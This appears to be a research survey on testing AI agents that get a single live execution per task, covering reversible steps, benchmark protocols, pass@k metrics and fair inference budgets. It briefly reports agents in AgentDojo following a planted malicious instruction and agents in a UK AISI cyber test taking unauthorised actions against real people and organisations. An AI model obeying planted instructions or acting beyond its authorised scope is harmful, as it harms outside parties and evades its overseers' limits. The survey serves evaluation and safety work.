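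The prices and purchases were simulated, but some evidence suggests that agents do act together. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, a single planted instruction led, on average, 84 per cent of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action.

### Several live turns on AppWorld

If live steps are reversible, an agent could perhaps skip the checks beforehand and learn from the results. LeVine and colleagues tested this most directly on AppWorld, with 90 tasks, ten trials of each and up to eight turns per trial. They compared two agents with the same tool documentation. One ran each block of code unchecked, while the other used RubricRefine on each block before running it.

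Extra turns helped the unchecked agent substantially, because it could look at the applications' state and recover from visible errors. The checked agent's lead narrowed but never disappeared, and it was statistically significant from the third turn through the eighth. LeVine and colleagues attribute this to silent failures, which extra turns don't reveal. The checked agent also used more computation, though, so some of its lead may come from the extra reasoning.

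The results for small numbers of turns are less certain. The researchers let every agent take up to eight turns and counted how many tasks it had completed by each turn, but they didn't run separate tests with limits of two or three. An agent that knew it had only three turns might have put more work into each one.

The two approaches did not work well together at first. In AppWorld, each block can use variables that earlier blocks created, and RubricRefine sometimes renamed or dropped these variables when it repaired a block. It caused about twice as many execution failures as it fixed, and the checked agent did worse than the unchecked one. The fix was to give the checker a list of the current variables and reject any repair that used an unknown one. A check between live steps therefore has to account for what the earlier steps have done.

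The experiment supports checking each block even when the agent can correct itself later. It doesn't show that eight turns would be safe on a real system, because the results cover only how many tasks succeeded, not what the failed runs changed. LeVine and colleagues accept that checking first may not be worthwhile where execution is reversible and takes few resources. It is probably most sensible to let the agent read freely, check any block that changes something, and compare the actual changes with the approved ones before the next block runs.

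### Steps that still get only one run

With these protections in place, only some steps of the Lisbon trip still need the one-run rule.

| Step | Available protection | What a mistake leaves behind | Live runs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for fares | None needed | Nothing, if searches are free | As many as the quota allows |
| Update the travel company's own records | A branch or an open transaction | Nothing, if the agent discards the changes | Any number before saving |
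| Book a refundable hotel or car | An idempotent call and a cancellation | Perhaps a fee, or a lost room | Another after a confirmed cancellation |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | An idempotent call, against duplicates only | The cost of the ticket | One |
| Send the confirmation email | Staging until the bookings succeed | A message the recipient may act on | One |

The same applies to bank transfers that the sender can't recall, deletions without a tested backup and laboratory measurements that use up a sample. It also applies to any unclassified action until someone has established how to undo it, and to a refundable booking whose outcome is unknown, unless the provider supports idempotent calls or the agent can confirm what happened. EffectMatch similarly requires a new approval for a retry if the system crashes after an approval has been used.

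Leaving the irreversible call until last also makes correction easier. An agent booking a trip with a non-refundable ticket should reserve the refundable hotel and car and check the rental desk's hours before buying the ticket. If the car is unavailable, the agent can cancel the hotel and lose little. If the hotel is also non-refundable, no order removes the risk, so the agent has to check that the two purchases work together before making either.

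## Building a test that allows one live execution per task

An operator who plans to let an agent buy a non-refundable ticket needs to know how often its one run succeeds and what a failed run leaves behind. Most agent benchmarks don't measure this, because they let the agent read each result and correct its mistakes. Some check only whether the agent reached the goal, as in the Venmo test that passed a run with a duplicate payment.

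### The protocol

The following protocol combines practices from several recent benchmarks with the limit of one execution.

1. **Fix the information.** The testers list everything the agent may see before it acts.
2. **Classify the reads.** They decide which look-ups count as live execution.
3. **Fix the rerun rule.** They state which faults in the test equipment permit a rerun.
4. **Reset and record.** The harness returns the environment to its starting state, saves a copy of that state and starts the agent with an empty history.
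5. **Prepare.** The agent drafts, checks and rehearses within its pre-execution inference budget.
6. **Freeze.** The harness saves the chosen program and allows no more changes. If the agent hands the task back instead, the trial ends here.
7. **Run once.** The harness executes the saved program.
8. **Compare.** The harness lists every difference between the system's state now and the copy from step 4.
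9. **Score.** The scorer grades the goal and the unwanted changes separately.

Each further trial repeats steps 4 to 9.

### What the agent sees before it acts

Documentation matters more here than in an ordinary test, because the agent can't learn how a tool works by trying it. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. In one version, the agents got only the name and address of the service and had to work out the rest by sending requests. Providing the relevant documentation raised the share of tasks passed by seven percentage points. On Box, it raised scores by 19 points for tasks that used a newly introduced feature and by three points for the others. Under the single-attempt rule, an agent without documentation would have to rely on its training alone.

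The testers should give the agent the same documentation that the operator will have, including its mistakes. They should let the agent practise in a spare copy of the test environment only if the operator will have such a copy too. Otherwise, a practice run there counts as live execution.

The testers can check each call they classified as a read by running it in a fresh environment and comparing the state before and after. Any call that changes the state counts as execution.

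The harness has to save the program the model writes, because the model may write a different one if asked again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that output varied even at temperature 0, which is supposed to make it repeatable. In two runs on the same Django bug, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. In one run, it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole folder and fixed the bug.

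### Comparing the system before and after

Agent-Diff shows how to compare the two states. It treats each service as a set of tables and sorts the differences into three groups:

- added: records that exist only after the run
- deleted: records that existed only before it
- changed: records with the same identifier but different contents

The scorer has a list of expected changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as timestamps. Any other change fails the task. In one Box task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one. If it does both but also renames a folder, it scores zero. The same rule would have caught the second Venmo payment.

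The copied services leave out internal effects such as notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant because the agent can't see them. But other people can see them, so if moving a meeting sends an email to twelve guests, a test for live deployment should record those emails as changes.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how many failures a weaker check would miss. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and company support desks. Thinkingbox compares the final database with the correct one and rejects missing, wrong or extra changes. In 81 per cent of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, the agent made at least one call that changes data and then ended normally, so a test that looked only for those signs would have accepted these runs. Of all the failed runs, 43 per cent left an unintended extra change.

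Thinkingbox allows only one correct final state per task, which excludes tasks with several good outcomes. Many hotels might suit the Lisbon traveller, so a scorer for that trip would need a set of conditions instead of one fixed answer.

A before-and-after comparison also misses damage that the agent repairs during the run. An agent that buys two tickets for the same train and then cancels one can finish in the right state. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore logs every event and scores the goal, the process and the evidence separately. An agent that holds two tickets at any point fails on process, even if it cancels one later. The evidence score covers what the agent reports, such as whether the itinerary it sends to the traveller matches the bookings. For 477 of its tasks, Thinkingbox doesn't check what the agent tells the user.

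The scorer needs testing too. Zhu and colleagues wrote 147 deliberately wrong solutions, each of which had to fail for a particular reason, and confirmed that doing nothing never counted as success.

### Calls that may or may not have worked

A test should include a call whose reply leaves its outcome unclear, since this is where agents often make duplicate payments. AGIBenchmark does this with pairs of hidden worlds. In 12 of its 24 tasks, the first attempt at an important action, such as a booking or a refund, returns a status like "pending", but the action took effect in only one of the two worlds. The agent has seen the same information in both up to that point, so it can't tell which world it is in.

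| Response to the unclear reply | The action took effect | The action did not take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on without checking | Correct | The booking is missing |
| Retry at once | Duplicate booking | Correct |
| Check, then retry only if necessary | Correct | Correct |

Fifteen open-weight models did each task once in each world. They completed 70 of 180 runs when the reply was clear, 67 of 180 when the reply was unclear but the action had taken effect, and 14 of 180 when the reply was unclear and the action had not taken effect. A test that included unclear replies only where the action had taken effect would have made them look almost harmless. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully retried, which suggests that most agents carried on regardless.

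The models tested were compressed ones that run on a laptop or a single graphics card, and three of them completed none of the 24 tasks even under normal conditions. The size of the drop may not hold for stronger agents, but the paired design works for any agent. Under the single-attempt rule, the program itself has to perform the check. The testers run the procedure once in each of the pair's two worlds, and an agent passes the pair only if both programs leave their worlds in the right state.

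### Faults that permit a rerun

If testers decide after a crash whether to repeat a run, the score may influence their decision. Zhu and colleagues set their rule beforehand. If a server or framework fault ended a run, they repeated it once and kept both records. They counted a run without repeating it if the model exhausted its budget, got stuck or wrote an unreadable tool call.

None of the 1,080 final runs ended in an infrastructure fault. In 60 runs, however, a small NVIDIA model wrote its tool call in a format that the server software didn't recognise. These runs still counted as failures, although they reflect the match between the model and the software more than the model's ability. In another run, the laptop went to sleep for 41 minutes, but that result also stood because the run ended for a reason attributable to the model under the rule.

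Thinkingbox is stricter and counts system errors as failures, although it first resends a model request up to five times after certain temporary server errors. Either policy is acceptable if the testers announce it in advance.

When a fault interrupts a single-attempt test, whether the result counts should depend mainly on whether the fault could also happen in deployment. If the simulated airline times out, the result should count because a real airline can time out too, but testers can reset everything and rerun the trial if the test database crashes. A fault before the first live call leaves the attempt unused, so the harness can restart the saved program.

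### Repeating a test of a one-run rule

The limit of one live execution applies within each trial, so testers can still run the many trials they need to measure a success rate. Between trials, they reset the environment, clear the agent's history and repeat the whole procedure from the first draft. The agent learns nothing from earlier trials, so each one represents a separate deployment. In Reflexion, only the first trial would qualify, because the agent keeps notes on its failures.

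Rerunning the saved program would not measure how often the agent writes a good program. In an environment that always behaves the same way, it would give the same result every time.

### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has *n* trials at a task and *c* of them succeed. Three scores summarise the results:

- pass@1 = *c* / *n*
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

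C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all *k* succeed. A benchmark averages each score over its tasks.

Say an agent tries the Lisbon booking five times and succeeds three times. Its pass@1 is 60 per cent. The five trials form ten pairs. Both trials succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 30 per cent. Both fail in one pair and at least one succeeds in the other nine, so pass@2 is 90 per cent.

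Pass@1 is the right metric for a task that the agent will do once in deployment. Pass@k applies when an operator can execute the task *k* times and keep a success, which on a live booking system would mean buying several trips to get one right. It could also apply to an agent that writes *k* drafts and runs one, but only if its verifier always recognised a correct draft. Pass^k matters when the same job is repeated and every run has to work.

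The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In Thinkingbox, each model attempted all 507 tasks 20 times:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks solved every time | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, with a difference well within the margin of error. With 20 tries per task, Kimi-K3 solves far more tasks, but GPT-6 Astra is much more consistent. It succeeded on every try or failed on every try for 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3. An operator who tests GPT-6 Astra beforehand can learn which tasks to give it and which to keep for a person, but the same testing would usually leave the result of Kimi-K3's one live run uncertain.

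The pass^20 figures are slightly high. Li and colleagues calculated them as (*c*/*n*)^*k*, because the formula above gives zero for any task with fewer than *k* successes. A task solved in 19 of 20 trials therefore counts as 36 per cent of a success. Counting only the tasks solved in every trial gives 45.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4 per cent for Kimi-K3. The figure for Claude Opus 5 already equals this stricter count, so it may come from a different calculation.

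These agents worked step by step and could ask a simulated customer questions, so the scores measure how repeatable ordinary agent runs are. They don't predict how the same models would do with one frozen program.

None of the three scores distinguishes a harmless failure from a harmful one. A single-attempt test should also report how many trials left unwanted changes and how many ended with the agent handing the task back. Otherwise, an agent that stops before a bad purchase gets the same score as one that makes it.

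### Counting rounds as well as attempts

A pass@1 score doesn't show how many times the agent read a live result and adjusted its plan. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, add a limit on these interactions. PASS@(*k*, *T*) is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds when each allows at most *T* rounds of interaction with the environment. It uses the pass@k formula, where *c* is the number of successful trials under the limit *T*.

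In their experiments, a round is one search. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film and then for the director. With *T* at 1, it can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets. In code mode, one program could make both searches if it can pick out the director's name from the first result. A test should therefore state what counts as a round. If a round is one executed program, the single-attempt rule corresponds to *k* = 1 and *T* = 1, and LeVine and colleagues' AppWorld test corresponds to *k* = 1 and *T* = 8.

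Zhai and colleagues ran 64 fresh attempts for every value of *T*, so they tested each limit separately, unlike the AppWorld experiment.

They also argue that the score can never fall as *T* rises, because an agent that has already succeeded doesn't use the extra rounds. That is reasonable for searches, but an agent that changes things may use the extra rounds to do damage, as the step-by-step agents in SIMMER did.

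Their results also show why a high *k* can mislead. With up to five searches and 64 attempts per question, a small model solved 77 of 100 two-step questions at least once, and 81 after reinforcement learning. At the smallest values of *k*, the two versions were almost tied, so an operator with one live run would have seen almost no benefit from the training.

### How many trials are enough

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a score varies when the same test is repeated under the same conditions. They ran three coding models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For a given set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A two-point gain based on one benchmark run of each method may therefore be due to chance.

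The number of full benchmark runs needed for each method is roughly

16 × (*σ* / *d*)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the score between runs and *d* is the difference to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With the study's median *σ* of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes nine runs per method and a one-point difference takes 36.

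Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. If each of the 48 tasks in LeVine and colleagues' main experiment varied as much as these bugs, *σ* would be nearly five points, and detecting a five-point difference would take about 15 runs. Their ten trials are more than enough to detect RubricRefine's average gain of 24 points, but not enough to rank methods that score close together.

Repeating the same tasks also can't show how an agent will do on different ones. Li and colleagues estimated the uncertainty due to the choice of tasks by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from their results. Even with 10,140 trials, Kimi-K3's estimated pass@1 ranged from 54 to 60 per cent.

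### Scores that include repairs

Some tests let a person point out a fault and then give the agent credit for fixing it, so the total score can hide how often the agent succeeded the first time. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, shows this with 90 runs in which agents built the same web application and an evaluator marked 14 features. A feature earned three points if it worked the first time, two if it worked after one correction and one if it never fully worked.

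At the same reasoning setting, the application's Docker package, which lets it run on other machines, worked first time in 5 of 26 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7. The models' average scores were much closer, at 40.7 and 41.3 points out of 42. An agent that fails on the first try and then repairs the fault loses only one point, but it fails under the single-attempt rule.

A higher reasoning setting raised the share of Opus 4.7 runs with no first-try faults from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18 and cost 9 to 29 per cent more. This seems to support spending more before execution, but the gain disappeared when the instructions also included a paragraph about visual design, with only one run in six faultless at either setting. The study covers a single application, and "first try" means before the evaluator reported a fault, when the agent had already run its own code. A single-attempt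 test would also have to save the program before the agent first runs it.

### Keeping the test away from real systems

A test environment protects real systems only if the agent can't reach them. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations over the internet, which the testers had deliberately left accessible. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence that this caused harm. AISI published a further analysis in October 2026.

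The institute now plans tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during the test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Agent-Diff is a model for the network controls because it intercepts all of the agent's network traffic and sends it to the copied services. A single-attempt test should do the same and use accounts and payment details that don't work anywhere else.

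## Giving every method the same budget before execution

Even a careful single-attempt test can favour the wrong method if one method uses much more inference than the other before its run. Suppose a model's draft programs are correct 60 per cent of the time and a verifier always identifies a correct one. Two independent drafts will include a correct one 84 per cent of the time, and three will do so 94 per cent of the time. A researcher who compares a debate between five agents with a single draft will probably find that the debate does better, but five plain drafts might have done as well. To find out whether the debate itself helps, the researcher has to give both methods the same pre-execution inference budget.

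### What counts towards the budget

Every model call before the live run should count, including calls whose output the method throws away.

| Work before the run | What researchers can easily leave out |
|---|---|
| Writing programs | Drafts that the method discards |
| Writing a checklist | The tool documentation that the model reads first |
| Scoring | Calls to a separate verifier model |
| Revising | The old draft and the feedback, which the model has to read again |
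| Simulating | The simulator's replies and its requests to the real system |
| Choosing | Calls that compare or summarise the candidates |
| Recovering from errors | Repeated calls after an unreadable reply |

*CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) follows a rule of this kind. A model develops several lines of reasoning while a controller decides which to extend, repair or drop. Generation, evaluation, verification, repair and the controller's decisions all count towards a cap of 16 calls. The method averaged 79.3 over 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.3 for the best rival search method and 71.6 for choosing among 16 samples. If the controller's calls had not counted, some of that lead could have come from extra computation. The rule still counts a one-line check and a full solution as one call each.

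One-off work, such as training a simulator or collecting a list of common planning errors, needs a separate entry in the budget. If it costs $50 and serves 1,000 tasks, it adds five cents to the cost of each task.

### Tokens, calls, time and money

The price of a token depends on the model and on whether the model reads or writes it. Calls are easy to count but vary greatly in length. Running time depends on how busy the servers are and how many calls run at once. A budget set in money limits what the operator pays, but prices change.

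Whether a budget is set in tokens or dollars can make a large difference. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents supply conflicting or outdated information. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna used 450 million tokens at a cost of $86, while Claude Opus 5 used 511 million at a cost of $2,631.

Changing the unit in which the budget is measured can reverse the ranking of two methods, even when they use the same model. In this invented example, the Drafts method writes up to eight short programs in parallel, scores them in parallel and runs the best. The Repair method reasons at length about one program and checks it, then rewrites and rechecks it until the budget runs out. Reading costs $2 per million tokens, writing costs $8 per million, and the model writes 100 tokens a second.

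| | Drafts, for each program written and scored | Repair, for each call |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens read | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens written | 400 | 3,000 |
| Cost | 0.92 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Time | 4 seconds, however many programs | 30 seconds |

Suppose Drafts solves 74 per cent of tasks with five programs and 78 per cent with eight, while Repair solves 65 per cent with no repairs, 77 per cent with one and 79 per cent with four.

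| Cap per task | Drafts | Repair | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 5 programs, 74% | 1 repair, 77% | Repair |
| 10 calls | 5 programs, 74% | 4 repairs, 79% | Repair |
| 8 cents | 8 programs, 78% | No repair, 65% | Drafts |
| 60 seconds | 8 programs, 78% | No repair, 65% | Drafts |

Repair involves much more writing, which is the slow and expensive part. An operator should set the budget in whichever unit measures the scarce resource, such as time if a traveller is waiting or money if the bookings can run overnight. Researchers don't know which resource will be scarce, so they should report all four units.

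Researchers also have to choose between giving methods equal caps and matching how much they actually use. With GPT-4.1 and a cap of five rounds, RubricRefine stopped after an average of 1.76 rounds, while best-of-N always wrote five candidates. Equal caps suit an operator who has to limit how much any single task uses. Matching average use shows which method performs better on the same total budget. Researchers can match the averages by adjusting each method's cap on a separate set of tasks.

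### Auditing RubricRefine's comparison

LeVine and colleagues matched their methods by "the number of pre-execution reasoning opportunities", allowing up to five rounds or five candidates. This limit did not count writing the checklist or scoring against it, and the single pass got only one call. They also recorded each method's usage with GPT-4.1.

| Method | Success | Tokens per task | Seconds per task | Live executions allowed |
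|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 65% | 814 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Self-Debug | 75% | 2,483 | 3.1 | Up to 5 |
| Best-of-N | 62% | 5,987 | 10.1 | 1 |
| RubricRefine, fixed checklist | 80% | 12,748 | 14.1 | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 60% | 18,375 | 29.6 | 1 |
| RubricRefine | 85% | 27,877 | 30.0 | 1 |
| Best-of-N, fixed checklist | 73% | 42,282 | 55.7 | 1 |
| Best-of-N, task checklist | 76% | 53,476 | 76.6 | 1 |

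The other rows make it unlikely that RubricRefine's lead over the single pass is due to its much larger budget. Self-Refine used about 23 times as many tokens as the single pass and scored lower. Best-of-N with a task checklist is the most useful control because it builds and applies the same kind of checklist as RubricRefine. It used nearly twice as many tokens as RubricRefine and scored nine points lower. On the other models with published token counts, RubricRefine used 43 to 50 per cent fewer tokens than this control.

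The comparison doesn't establish that RubricRefine is the best use of about 28,000 tokens. No baseline gave the model that many tokens to reason in a single pass. Such a baseline would be a serious competitor now that developers train models to reason at length. Plain best-of-N could have written about 23 drafts with the same number of tokens, but it probably still wouldn't have matched RubricRefine, since choosing among five drafts did no better than writing one.

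With GPT-4.1, the checklist tailored to the task scored five points higher than the fixed one but used 2.2 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than from the tailoring.

Self-Debug took 3.1 seconds, compared with 30.0 for RubricRefine, and used about an eleventh of the tokens, but scored ten points lower. Many operators would prefer Self-Debug when running a draft is harmless, but the single-attempt rule excludes it. A larger token budget would hardly have helped this version because it retried only after an exception.

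RubricRefine's time advantage over best-of-N depends on whether the calls run in sequence or in parallel. Judging by the recorded times, best-of-N probably wrote and scored its candidates one after another. Based on the difference between the two methods, each candidate took roughly 14 seconds and the checklist about five. Running all five candidates in parallel would have cut the time for best-of-N with a task checklist to about 19 seconds, less than RubricRefine's 30, without changing its success rate.

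LeVine and colleagues estimated the cost per task at about 14 cents for RubricRefine, 27 cents for best-of-N with a task checklist and 0.4 cents for a single pass. They assumed equal numbers of input and output tokens. RubricRefine's prompts are long, so it probably uses far more input tokens than output tokens. If nine tenths of its tokens were input, it would cost about 7 cents per task.

### Teams, repeated samples and retries

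Teams of agents usually think more in total than one agent does, so comparisons that don't match their budgets tend to favor teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested single agents and five kinds of team on questions that required several linked facts. They gave each the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. A single agent could use the whole budget *B* on one chain of reasoning. In the simplest team, a planner divided the question into *k* steps, each worker used up to *B*/*k* tokens and passed on its result, and another agent combined the results.

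With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, debating agents averaged 37 per cent and the single agent 29 per cent. With 500, the single agent averaged 39 per cent and the debating agents 38. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. Counting prompt tokens too would have made the teams look worse, since each member has to read the question or the other agents' messages.

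They also give a theoretical reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can see and *M* the messages that the team derives from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Passing messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it sees, so a team may catch up when the material is long or confusing. It also ignores the work of extracting an answer from the information. RubricRefine's checklist adds nothing to the instruction and the tool documentation, yet it helps the model find mistakes.

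Methods given the same token budget may not use the same number of tokens. A single call to Gemini 2.5 produced far less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while teams of agents produced more under the same total because they made several calls. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 500 tokens, two kinds of team scored 66 per cent on one benchmark and the single agent scored 60 per cent, but the teams may have done better only because they produced more reasoning. Researchers should record the number of tokens a model used rather than the number they requested, and be wary of a provider's count when the reasoning is hidden.

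Repeated sampling can also beat an agent that works on one solution at length. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared three methods on 216 programming-contest problems, with a cap of $2 per problem and a separate cap of 50 model calls. Repeated sampling kept asking the model for complete solutions. The second method gave the whole budget to one coding agent that could run and debug its code, and the third divided the budget among three such agents. Repeated sampling solved the most problems at every budget, whether measured in dollars or calls.

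Dong and Shigida recommend comparing methods by

−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* is its cost. Suppose a plain attempt costs 10 cents and works 30 per cent of the time, while an agent run costs 40 cents and works 60 per cent of the time. They score 3.6 and 2.3 per dollar. Four plain attempts cost as much as one agent run, and at least one of them succeeds 76 per cent of the time.

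Like pass@k, this measure assumes that something reliably identifies a successful attempt. In the experiment, the contest's official judge did this, and a method needed only one accepted solution, so it could make up to 50 live attempts under the cap on calls. An agent with one live execution has no such judge, and the GPT-4.1 results for best-of-N show that extra drafts can then bring no benefit.

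Repeating an attempt that uses tools takes a lot of computation. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared ways of improving a ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash, counting all the text the model processed, including tool results. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K need little tool use, unlike the look-up questions in HotPotQA.

| Method | HotPotQA accuracy | HotPotQA tokens per task | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens per task |
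|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3% | 9,162 | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| One run, then a revised answer | 39.2% | 12,399 | 85.9% | 4,752 |
| Three runs and a vote | 44.4% | 27,846 | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Three runs, combined by a model | 42.8% | 35,398 | 87.7% | 13,945 |
| Up to seven runs with criticism (Reflexion) | 46.0% | 46,567 | 84.7% | 5,676 |

Revising the answer added ten points in mathematics and used 28 per cent more tokens. On HotPotQA it added about one point, well within the variation between runs. The revision step makes no new tool calls, so it is the only improvement in the table that wouldn't repeat side effects on a live system, though it can't undo any that the first run caused.

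The Reflexion row isn't a fair comparison because Simhadri's software stopped the retries as soon as an answer matched the official one, which a deployed agent couldn't know. Stopping early saved tokens and kept the agent from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Simhadri acknowledges that both the cost and the accuracy are optimistic.

### When one cap affects models unequally

The same step limit can be ample for one model and far too low for another. In the benchmark by Lai and colleagues, the standard limit is 20 steps per task, and the reference solutions average about ten. With that limit, Claude Opus 5 at high effort solved 25.2 per cent of tasks and ran out of steps on only 0.5 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 12.8 per cent. With 40 steps, Gemini rose to 29.2 per cent, slightly ahead of Opus 5, which gained less than two points. Another 20 steps added only 1.5 points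 to Gemini's score, so 40 was nearly enough for it.

The benchmark's main ranking includes results obtained under different step limits. GPT-6 Astra came first with 28.7 per cent, but it averaged 26.1 steps per task, so its limit must have been higher than 20.

More reasoning can also use up a budget without improving results. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 13.5 per cent of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 3.0 per cent at high effort, where it ran out of steps on 89 per cent of them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to repetitive loops.

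These steps are actions on a simulated computer, so a higher limit also allows more live actions. A limit on drafting could be just as uneven. In RubricRefine, GPT-4.1 stopped after its first draft on 35 per cent of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued to a second round on almost all of them. A limit of one round would prevent nearly all of Sonnet's repairs.

### Having a budget and knowing about it

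Telling an agent its budget changes both the limit and the prompt. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects with a placebo, an unrelated sentence of similar length. An open-weight Qwen model worked on 136 small bug-fixing tasks four times under each condition. The cap of 1,532 tokens was enough for about two attempts at a fix.

| Cap enforced | Sentence added to the prompt | Bugs fixed | Tokens per run |
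|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | States the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | Unrelated | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 609 |

The cap lowered success by 20 points and token use by 94 per cent. Announcing the cap recovered 4.4 points, but a placebo, an unrelated sentence, recovered 7.2. Without the placebo, the researchers would have attributed the 4.4-point recovery to the announcement. Compared with the placebo, the announcement lowered success by 2.8 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. Updating the agent on its remaining budget at every turn also did no better than a neutral message (58.0 against 58.7 per cent).

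Nabi and colleagues tested only one placebo sentence, which described the task as part of an automated evaluation and could have had its own effect. Larger models might also make better use of a stated budget. Agents are bad at estimating their token use but can easily count rounds, so a stated limit of three drafts might work better than one of 1,500 tokens. When comparing methods, it is safest to give every agent the same information about its budget and to test any added instruction against neutral text of the same length.

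### Plotting success against budget

When researchers compare methods at one cap, the result can depend heavily on which cap they chose. They should run each method at several caps and plot its success rate against its average token use and, separately, its average cost. These curves would show that Gemini 3.8 Flash needs about 40 steps, and that LeVine and colleagues could have used far fewer than five rounds. RubricRefine levelled off after its first repair, but best-of-N with a task checklist was still improving at five candidates, so it might catch up with more candidates, though it would use even more tokens and money.

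Separate runs at each budget cap are more reliable than budget curves reconstructed afterwards. Simhadri built such curves by putting the tasks that used the least budget first, but an operator can know that order only after running every task. Ordering tasks this way makes small budgets look more productive than they would be.

Live executions need their own column because no fixed rate converts them into tokens: a second search may be free, while a second booking may cost $400. Next to each curve, researchers should report the average and maximum number of live executions per task, along with the test's counts of unwanted changes and handed-back tasks. Self-Debug's curve would then be labelled "up to five executions", and an operator whose programs only read data could reasonably choose it.

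The curve also shows what each extra success costs. At LeVine and colleagues' prices, moving from a single pass to RubricRefine with a fixed checklist raises GPT-4.1's success rate by 15 percentage points for about six cents more per task, or about 40 cents per extra success. Tailoring the checklist adds another five points for 7.6 cents more, or about $1.50 per extra success. For the non-refundable Lisbon trip, where success is worth $600 more than failure, the tailored checklist is well worth its cost. For a look-up where a correct answer is worth 50 cents more than a wrong one, the fixed checklist is the better choice.
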